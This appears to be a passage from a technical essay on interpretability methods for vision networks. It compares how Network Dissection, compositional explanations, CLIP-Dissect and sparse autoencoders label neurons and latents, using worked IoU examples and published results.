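Sometimes the scores are equal and only the wording differs. For one channel, beam search gave "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the optimal search gave "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The first formula suggests that the channel ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset has none to test this on, and both formulas cover exactly the same pixels. La Rosa and Gilpin reasonably prefer the second formula, but their preference can't be based on IoU, which is the same for both.

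### What an overlap of 0.07 means

How low an IoU of 0.073 is depends on the sizes of the neuron's firing mask and the concept's mask. If they are equally large, about 14% of each mask overlaps the other, so 86% of the firing is outside the concept. That sounds too low to justify the word "recognises", but it is still far above chance. Two unrelated masks that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would have an IoU of about 0.0025.

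Now suppose tables cover 5% of all pixels, while the neuron fires on 0.5%. Even if it fires only on tables, its IoU cannot exceed 0.1. A score of 0.073 then means about 75% of the pixels it fires on are table pixels, although it fires on only 7.5% of all table pixels. We could fairly call this neuron specific to tables. A neuron that fires mostly on tables can thus have the same score as one that fires mostly on other things.

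Two further measures separate these cases. *Activation coverage* is the share of the neuron's firing that falls inside the formula's regions, and *detection accuracy* is the share of those regions on which the neuron fires. They correspond to a latent's specificity and sensitivity, respectively. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) reports both for all 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, with each channel's activations divided into five ranges instead of cut at a single threshold. In the highest range, with human annotations, the means were 0.070 for IoU, 18% for activation coverage and 14% for detection accuracy.

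On average, more than four-fifths of a channel's strongest firing in this layer falls outside the regions that its best formula describes, so the low scores are not just a result of comparing small firing masks with large objects. The average includes channels that nobody would call interpretable, and individual channels may match their formulas much better. Still, the best formula found for a channel does not necessarily describe what the channel recognises.

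The cut-off of 0.04 is too low to exclude channels that fire mostly outside the concept. If a channel's mask and the concept's mask are equally large, the channel can pass with 92% of its mask outside the concept. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls the cut-off surprisingly low and objects that Bau and colleagues do not explain it further. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks stable. This makes 0.04 adequate for comparing networks, which was their main use for it, but does not help to decide whether a particular channel should be called a "table detector".

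A high IoU can mislead as well. La Rosa and Gilpin tested a network trained to classify bird species on annotated photographs of ordinary scenes. The best matches included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. Neither concept occurs in the bird dataset. The channels did fire on those objects, so the scores correctly measure the overlap in these photographs. But the channels presumably learned something about birds that pool tables and cars happen to share, and the scene dataset has no label for it.

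The formula about tables or chairs in a dining room fits the places where neuron 56 activates most strongly at least as well as any other formula within the limits. This is a weaker claim than saying that the neuron recognises tables.

### A neuron that fires on the floor

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) needs no marked regions and keeps only one number per picture for each channel. It uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions that can score how well any phrase fits any picture. Each picture in a dataset is scored against each concept on a list, such as the 20,000 most common English words. By default, the method uses the mean of the channel's map as its number for a picture, and gives extra weight to the pictures that activate the channel most when matching these numbers to the CLIP scores.

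Two hypothetical channels, X and Y, each produce a 7 by 7 map. In every picture with a table, X is 4.9 at the three positions the table occupies, and Y is 4.9 at three positions on the floor beside it. Both are 0 everywhere else and in every picture without a table. The mean of each map is 3 × 4.9 / 49 = 0.3 when there is a table and 0 when there is not.

The two channels therefore have identical lists of numbers, and both correlate perfectly with the presence of a table, so CLIP-Dissect must give them the same label. If we treat the grid positions as pixels, X has an IoU of 1 with "table" and Y has an IoU of 0. Taking the maximum of each map instead of the mean would not distinguish the channels, because the maximum is 4.9 for both.

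Y may respond to tables even though its overlap with them is zero. A position in a deep convolutional layer draws on a large part of the picture, so Y may fire on the floor because a table stands next to it. Someone could use Y just as well as X to tell whether a photograph contains a table. Spatial overlap measures where a neuron fires, which may differ from the location of the information that makes it fire.

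CLIP-Dissect, the simpler method, can name neurons better than Network Dissection when a concept's location in the picture does not matter. Oikarinen and Weng tested both on the output neurons of a scene classifier, whose correct names are known because each stands for a scene class. With the same pictures and concepts, CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58% of the neurons and Network Dissection for 44%. Because the classes are whole scenes, the test does not measure how well either method locates a concept within a picture.

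### Thresholds, coarse maps and causes

The top 0.5% of activations may not be typical of the rest. The five activation ranges can be used to check this, but their scores are hard to compare. For the ResNet-18, La Rosa and Gilpin found a mean IoU of 0.219 in the lowest range, three times the score in the highest. They do not take this as a sign that weak activations are more meaningful, because many channels in the lowest range have no real alignment to find and end up with the same default formula, involving a common concept such as "building".

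The enlarged maps are also less precise than they look. On a picture 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 7 by 7 grid corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 pixels. If a neuron responds to a cup that covers 100 pixels and the neuron's firing mask is about the size of one cell, the IoU is at most about 0.1, even if the cup is entirely inside the mask. Interpolation smooths the mask's edges but adds no information about where in the cell the cup is. Small objects therefore tend to score lower than large ones, even when the network detects both equally well.

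Overlap also does not establish that the network uses the neuron to recognise the concept. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* makes this objection to Network Dissection and notes that the method does not test whether removing a channel would affect how the network handles the concept. For example, a channel could fire exactly on tables but have almost no influence on whether the network answers "dining room".

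Mu and Andreas found that their scene classifier tended to be more accurate on inputs that activated channels with higher IoU scores, with a correlation of 0.31. In a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, they compared formulas with whole sentence pairs instead of pixels, and the correlation was −0.60. Many of the neurons that were easy to describe followed crude shortcuts, such as treating certain words as a sign of contradiction. A good match between a neuron and a formula can therefore indicate either a skill or a flaw in the network.

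They also used the formulas, together with the weights from neurons to output classes, to choose words or image patches to insert into an input. These insertions changed the models' answers in predictable ways. This is better evidence of a causal role than overlap alone, but a pasted patch affects many neurons at once. Removing or changing the single channel would be a more direct test.

### Masks without annotators

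The most practical limit is the need for annotated pictures. *CoSy* (2024) explains that Network Dissection can only label a neuron with concepts that someone has marked pixel by pixel in a dataset.

La Rosa and Gilpin's open-vocabulary method replaces the human annotators with a segmentation model, CAT-Seg in most of their experiments. The user supplies a list of concepts, and the model labels each pixel with the concept that fits it best. The user can supply several lists, for example one of objects and one of colours, so that a pixel can still have more than one label. The rest of the procedure is the same as before.

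On the ResNet-18, generated masks gave a mean IoU of 0.079 in the highest activation range, compared with 0.070 for human annotations. The score measures only how well the masks agree with the channels, so the higher value does not show that the generated masks are more accurate. In a study, 100 participants rated how well the concepts from each source aligned with the highlighted regions, and both sources scored 3.53 out of 5.

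The two sources of masks often lead to different labels, however. In the highest range, the explanations had only 56% of their labels in common. Some differences are trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player" for what is probably the same object. Others are mistakes by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. In other cases, the channel seems to respond to a visual pattern that is on neither list, and each method gives a different approximate label.

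Users can correct some of these problems by changing the list. One channel's formula consisted of terms for brand names and had an IoU of 0.093, but its pictures seemed to show shop windows. When La Rosa and Gilpin added "shop" and "window shop" to the list and generated new masks, the search included them in the formula and the IoU rose. A user's wrong guess does little harm, because the search uses a new concept only if it improves the overlap. But repeated attempts make a chance match more likely, so it would be sensible to check the final formula on new pictures.

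Generated masks are most useful where no suitable annotations exist. For the bird classifier, participants rated the explanations' relevance 4.30 out of 5 when they came from generated masks for bird-related concepts, and 1.51 when they came from the annotated scenes that had produced "pool table". La Rosa and Gilpin did not include SAEs in any of these comparisons, and say that a fair test would require substantial adaptations.

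## What a sparse autoencoder can say about location

If a latent has a map, researchers can compute its IoU with "table", as Network Dissection does for a channel. Whether a latent has a map depends on which vectors the SAE receives, so the part of La Rosa and Gilpin's claim about location may be true of some SAEs but not others.

### Codes without positions

An SAE that receives pooled vectors returns one code per picture, so each latent has one value instead of a map. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and treats each one as a token. It also adds a *class token*, which gathers information about the whole picture. If the SAE receives only the class token, each latent again has one value per picture.

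When a layer's vectors are averaged before encoding, the code does not depend on how they were arranged. Suppose we rearrange the 49 vectors of a 7 by 7 grid so that the vectors from the table move from the bottom left to the top right. Their average stays the same, and so does the code, so no analysis of the code can tell the two arrangements apart. A network may also record position inside the vectors. The code could then include a latent for "object on the left", but this would give much less spatial detail than a map.

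Researchers can recover a location by tracing a latent's activity back to the picture. *SALVE* (2025) does this with Grad-FAM, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affect a latent. In a vision transformer, it highlighted the church building for a latent associated with churches and the dog for one associated with English springers. The location comes from this additional analysis of the network, which the weakest version of La Rosa and Gilpin's claim allows.

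### A map for every latent

Running the SAE separately at every position of a convolutional layer gives each latent a map with one value per grid cell. Sharma (2026) did this in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* for a network that recognises 70 families of aircraft. The layer has 768 channels on a 7 by 7 grid. The SAE has 8,192 latents and explained 99.8% of the variance on test pictures. Sharma picked eight latents with recognisable themes, such as landing gear, cockpit regions and the struts between a biplane's wings. The maps showed only roughly where these features were, and a latent for landing gear also fired on engines.

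Sharma then blurred parts of the pictures to see whether the locations mattered. For each latent, the test used the 50 cells that activated it most. The table gives averages over the eight latents.

| Blurred region | Fall in the latent's activation | Fall in the correct class's score | Changed predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latent's cell | 0.310 | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| A random cell | 0.033 | 0.080 | 0.5% |
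| 3 by 3 block around the latent's cell | 1.578 | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| 3 by 3 block around a random cell | 0.286 | 1.074 | 4.5% |

Blurring the latent's own cell reduced its activation about nine times as much as blurring a random cell, so the map carries information about location. But blurring the surrounding block as well had five times the effect of blurring the cell alone. Much of what activates a latent at one cell therefore lies outside that cell. Blurring a block around a random cell had nearly as much effect as blurring the latent's own cell, although the grid is so small that the random block sometimes overlaps the area around the latent's cell.

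Individual latents had little influence on the classifier, although the maps pointed to regions that it relies on. Setting one latent to zero at all 49 positions lowered the correct class's score by 0.098 on average and never changed a prediction. The study was small, used hand-picked latents, and had no annotated regions with which to compute an IoU.

Calculating one would require a different threshold from the one used for channels. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on the vision transformer DINOv2. An average of eight latents are active per token, so the average latent is active on 0.025% of tokens. For a typical latent, Network Dissection's 0.5% threshold would therefore be zero, and every position in the dataset would reach it. Researchers could instead count a latent as firing wherever its activation is above zero.

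With that rule, many accurate latents would still score badly. If tables cover 5% of all pixels and a latent fires on 0.025% of them, all on tables, its IoU is 0.005, one-eighth of Bau and colleagues' cut-off of 0.04. Latents for common concepts fire more often than average, but an SAE may split an object among several latents. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports separate latents for a rabbit's ears, face, body and paws. If each covered a quarter of the rabbit, none could have an IoU above 0.25 with "rabbit", although together they would match it exactly. A fair test would therefore score groups of latents as well as single ones.

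Curves present a similar problem. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on five of the network's early layers, sampling ten positions from each picture. Some latents closely matched the network's known curve-detecting neurons, and others responded to orientations that no known neuron covered. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that the neurons and the latents both split up one continuous range of orientations. Its method lets a group of directions act as a single unit, and one such unit stayed active for curves of every orientation. On the rim of a round plate, a latent for one orientation would fire on only one arc, so its map would match neither "rim" nor "plate" well.

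### From latent maps to a neuron's map

Even a perfect map for the "table" latent is not a map of any neuron. The decoder rebuilds a neuron's activation from the latents using the same weights at every position, so a neuron's map is approximately a weighted sum of the latents' maps, plus a constant. This follows from the decoder's equation and is not a published experimental result, but it can be used to work out when a latent's map and a neuron's map will lead to different labels.

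In this example, a picture has four cells. The "table" latent has the map (1, 1, 0, 0) and the "chair" latent has the map (0, 0, 1, 0). Both maps match the annotated regions exactly. The neuron has a bias of zero and decoder weights of 0.6 for "table" and 0.5 for "chair". The last row adds a small reconstruction error in cells 2 and 3.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
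| "Table" latent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Chair" latent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron, as reconstructed | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neuron, actual activation | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.55, the reconstructed neuron fires in cells 1 and 2, and "table" is a perfect description. With a threshold of 0.4, it also fires in cell 3. The IoU for "table" drops to 0.67, and the perfect description becomes "table OR chair". The latents' maps are the same in both cases. We need both the decoder weights and a threshold to label the neuron from these maps.

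The reconstruction error can also change the label. At a threshold of 0.55, the actual neuron fires in cells 1 and 3. "Table" now has an IoU of 0.33, "chair" 0.5 and "table OR chair" 0.67, so "table OR chair" replaces "table" as the best of the three labels. Yet the reconstruction explains 95% of this neuron's variance over the four cells.

Errors of this kind could matter a great deal because neuron labels usually depend on the highest 0.5% of activations. On a 7 by 7 grid, that is about one position in every four pictures. The SAE's loss averages over all positions, so a good overall score, such as the 99.8% in Sharma's study, does not guarantee accuracy at a particular channel's peaks. Gorton sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations because most positions, such as those on backgrounds, produce small ones. This may help the SAE reconstruct the peaks, but a given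 neuron does not necessarily peak where the activation vector is large.

One neuron in InceptionV1 fits the weighted-sum picture well. Earlier researchers called it a double curve detector because it responds to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton looked for the latents with the largest weights for this neuron and found three. Two respond to one orientation each, and the third responds to both. In two further SAEs with higher sparsity penalties, the third latent was weaker and the other two were stronger, so the first SAE may have failed to separate the orientations. If so, most of the neuron's map is the sum of two simpler maps, one for each kind of curve. But the three SAEs divide the same neuron's activity differently, so the maps researchers see depend partly on the penalty they choose.

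The trained SAE is therefore more informative about location than La Rosa and Gilpin's wording suggests. We can use its decoder and its codes at every position to estimate where any neuron in the layer fires. But this estimate has little practical value in itself, because running the SAE at every position requires the layer's activations, which already contain each neuron's exact map. The SAE adds a breakdown of that map by latent, with one part coming from the "table" latent and another from the "chair" latent.

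### Two latents in the same cell

The claim about spatial alignment can also mean that two concepts cover the same places within the region where a neuron fires. An SAE that runs at every position shows directly when two latents are active in the same cell. If the "table" and "wood" latents are often active together, the layer tends to represent the two concepts together. On a coarse grid, the concepts may still cover different pixels, since one cell could contain part of a steel table and part of a wooden floor.

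A sparse autoencoder also doesn't show how a neuron combines concepts. Suppose "table" has the map (1, 1, 0, 0) and "wood" has (0, 1, 1, 0), so both are active in cell 2. Neurons with different weights, or the same neuron with different thresholds, can follow any of the three rules that compositional explanations use.

| Bias | Weight for "table" | Weight for "wood" | Neuron's map | Threshold | Fires in | Matching rule |
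|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | (0.6, 1.1, 0.5, 0) | 0.4 | Cells 1, 2, 3 | Table OR wood |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | (0.6, 1.1, 0.5, 0) | 0.8 | Cell 2 | Table AND wood |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 | (1.1, 0.6, 0, 0.5) | 0.8 | Cell 1 | Table AND NOT wood |

The latents overlap in the same way in every row, so we cannot infer the rule from the overlap. This supports La Rosa and Gilpin's remark that SAEs do not reveal complex relationships between concepts without external tools.

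Their own algorithm could be one of those tools. They point out that it works on binary maps and does not depend on the kind of network that produced them. Researchers could therefore replace the annotated regions with the latents' maps and search for the formula over latents that best matches a neuron. This would remove the need for annotations, but a result such as "latent 12 AND NOT latent 40" would be only as informative as the names of those latents. The search would also need the neuron's own map, so the SAE alone would not be enough.

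### When patches exchange information

Most recent SAEs for vision are trained on transformers, where location is harder to interpret. A convolution combines nearby positions, so the area that affects a cell grows gradually from layer to layer. Attention lets each patch draw information from any other patch within a single layer, so a latent that is active at one patch may be responding to something on the other side of the picture.

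The maps still often look convincing. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 49,152 latents on every token near the end of a CLIP model, which divides a picture into a 14 by 14 grid of patches. To show where a latent was active, they brightened each patch in proportion to the latent's value, which gave a soft outline of the concept. In two pictures of hens in different styles and settings, the same latent was active on the hen, while other latents picked out yellow areas or a net. These illustrations do not measure how closely the outlines follow the objects.

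A latent's activation map can also look plausible when the latent has the wrong name. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, found a CLIP latent that responded to Brazilian landmarks, the country's flag and a famous pavement pattern, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. They searched for a counterpart in DINOv2 and found a latent that fired on the same Brazilian pictures, but its strongest activations in a large photograph collection were on lamps.

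Stevens and colleagues also altered latents to test what they do. They encode a patch's vector, change one latent, decode the result and add back the original reconstruction error, so that only that latent's contribution changes. They then pass the altered vectors to a second decoder, which labels each part of the picture. They report suppressing concepts such as "sand" or "grass" in these labels while leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. This is good evidence that the vectors at those patches contain information that the second decoder uses to label them, but it does not establish which part of the picture that information came from.

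In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), Han, Kim and Kwak investigated that question in a larger CLIP model. They trained an SAE for each layer on 500 million patches, then used an attribution method to trace a latent's activation back to the patches that caused it. In one picture, a latent they named "despair" was most active on a patch of empty floor, so an overlap score would have favoured "floor". The attribution method traced the activation to some spilled pills, and the latent fired only when pills appeared together with a frowning face.

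To check the attributions, they started with a blank picture and restored the original patches one at a time. The latent's activation recovered much faster when they restored patches in order of attribution, highest first, than when they started with the patches where the latent was most active. The attribution order did slightly better even for latents that fire on the object they represent. A mostly blank picture is an unusual input for the model, but both orders have this problem.

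Han and colleagues then inspected the first 100 latents in each layer by hand and marked those that were most active away from their apparent cause. Before the ninth layer they found very few, all active only on the class token. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22, where the marked latents represented abstract or composite ideas such as "three" or "knight in armour". They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective. If it is roughly right, most latents fire near what activates them, even late in the network, but researchers cannot assume this of a particular latent without checking.

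In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found that for several kinds of animal, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three latents most important for recognising the animal was active across the picture except where the animal was. When they masked the animal, the latent's activity disappeared. They call these "Elsewhere" concepts. Like the hypothetical channel that fires on the floor beside a table, the rabbit latent is active outside the object it depends on, so its IoU with "rabbit" is close to zero.

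A formula could describe such a latent if annotators added a "contains a rabbit" label that, like a scene label, covers the whole picture. "Contains a rabbit AND NOT rabbit" would then match the latent's map. With only the usual object labels, the search would probably return grass or another common background, and people might wrongly conclude that the network recognises rabbits by their surroundings.

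Other latents in the same dictionary have maps that say little about the objects in the picture:

- Three are active throughout the dataset and mark whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom. The last of these would overlap with "floor" simply because floors tend to be at the bottom of photographs.
- Hundreds are active only on *register tokens*, extra tokens that do not correspond to any patch. They respond to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting and motion blur.
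- The 50 latents most important for dividing a picture into objects all follow outlines. On an object of 8 by 8 patches, a latent that fired on the outermost ring would cover 28 of the 64 patches, for an IoU of 0.44, even if it located the outline perfectly.

Fel and colleagues also found that the feature directions were only slightly more concentrated on individual coordinates than random directions were, so a latent's map is a poor substitute for the map of any single coordinate here. La Rosa and Gilpin tested their method only on convolutional networks and say that matching a transformer's activations to annotated regions may need further research.

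*What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026) applies SAEs to small networks that take the coordinates of a point and return its colour. These networks process each point separately, so removing a latent can change the picture only where that latent was active. In one type of network, each latent was active in a small region of the plane, whatever the pictures showed. In another, the latents traced the outlines of pictures the network had memorised, and removing one could damage the whole image. So even when a latent's location reliably shows where it can affect the picture, the latent may represent only a place and no nameable concept.

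### Tests against marked regions

A few studies come closer to testing location numerically. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines a score called Spatial Localization Accuracy. For each picture, it takes the three most active latents in every layer and finds the token where each is most active. If a latent corresponds to a recognisable object, the test checks whether that token falls inside the rectangle annotators drew around the object.

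This is a much easier test than IoU. It uses only the latent's peak, so a latent that fires over the entire picture can pass. Rectangles also include background, and one that covers 40% of a picture would contain a randomly chosen token 40% of the time. A high score would show that latents tend to peak near their objects, but not that their maps match the objects' shapes.

*SegCompass* (2026) uses SAE latents in a system that marks the object a user asks about. A trained module selects and combines the SAE's 65,536 latents, then compares the result with the picture's features to produce a heatmap, so the system does not use the latents' own maps directly. If the heatmap fits the object well, the reason may be the trained module and not the latents, so we cannot judge from the system's accuracy how well the latents themselves locate objects.

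*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies one score to both latents and the original neurons. The score is high if the pictures that strongly activate a unit resemble one another. This is a reasonable way to compare how consistent latents and neurons are, but like CLIP-Dissect, it ignores where in the picture a unit fires.

No published study seems to have measured the IoU of both latents and neurons from the same layer against the same annotated regions. The experiment would be fairly simple on a convolutional layer after its ReLU, since Network Dissection provides the neuron scores and an SAE applied at every position provides the latent maps. The main difficulty would be making the comparison fair. Latents fire much less often than neurons under the usual threshold, so researchers would need to match the areas the two cover or report specificity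 and sensitivity separately. A dictionary of 8,192 latents also has more chances of an accidental match than a layer of 512 channels, so it would help to choose the best unit on one set of pictures and score it on another. Comparing each map with the annotations of unrelated pictures would expose latents that respond only to position.

If the latents scored higher, that would be good evidence that the layer locates tables more precisely than any of its neurons does. Researchers would still have to look at the neurons' maps to find out which neurons fire on the table.
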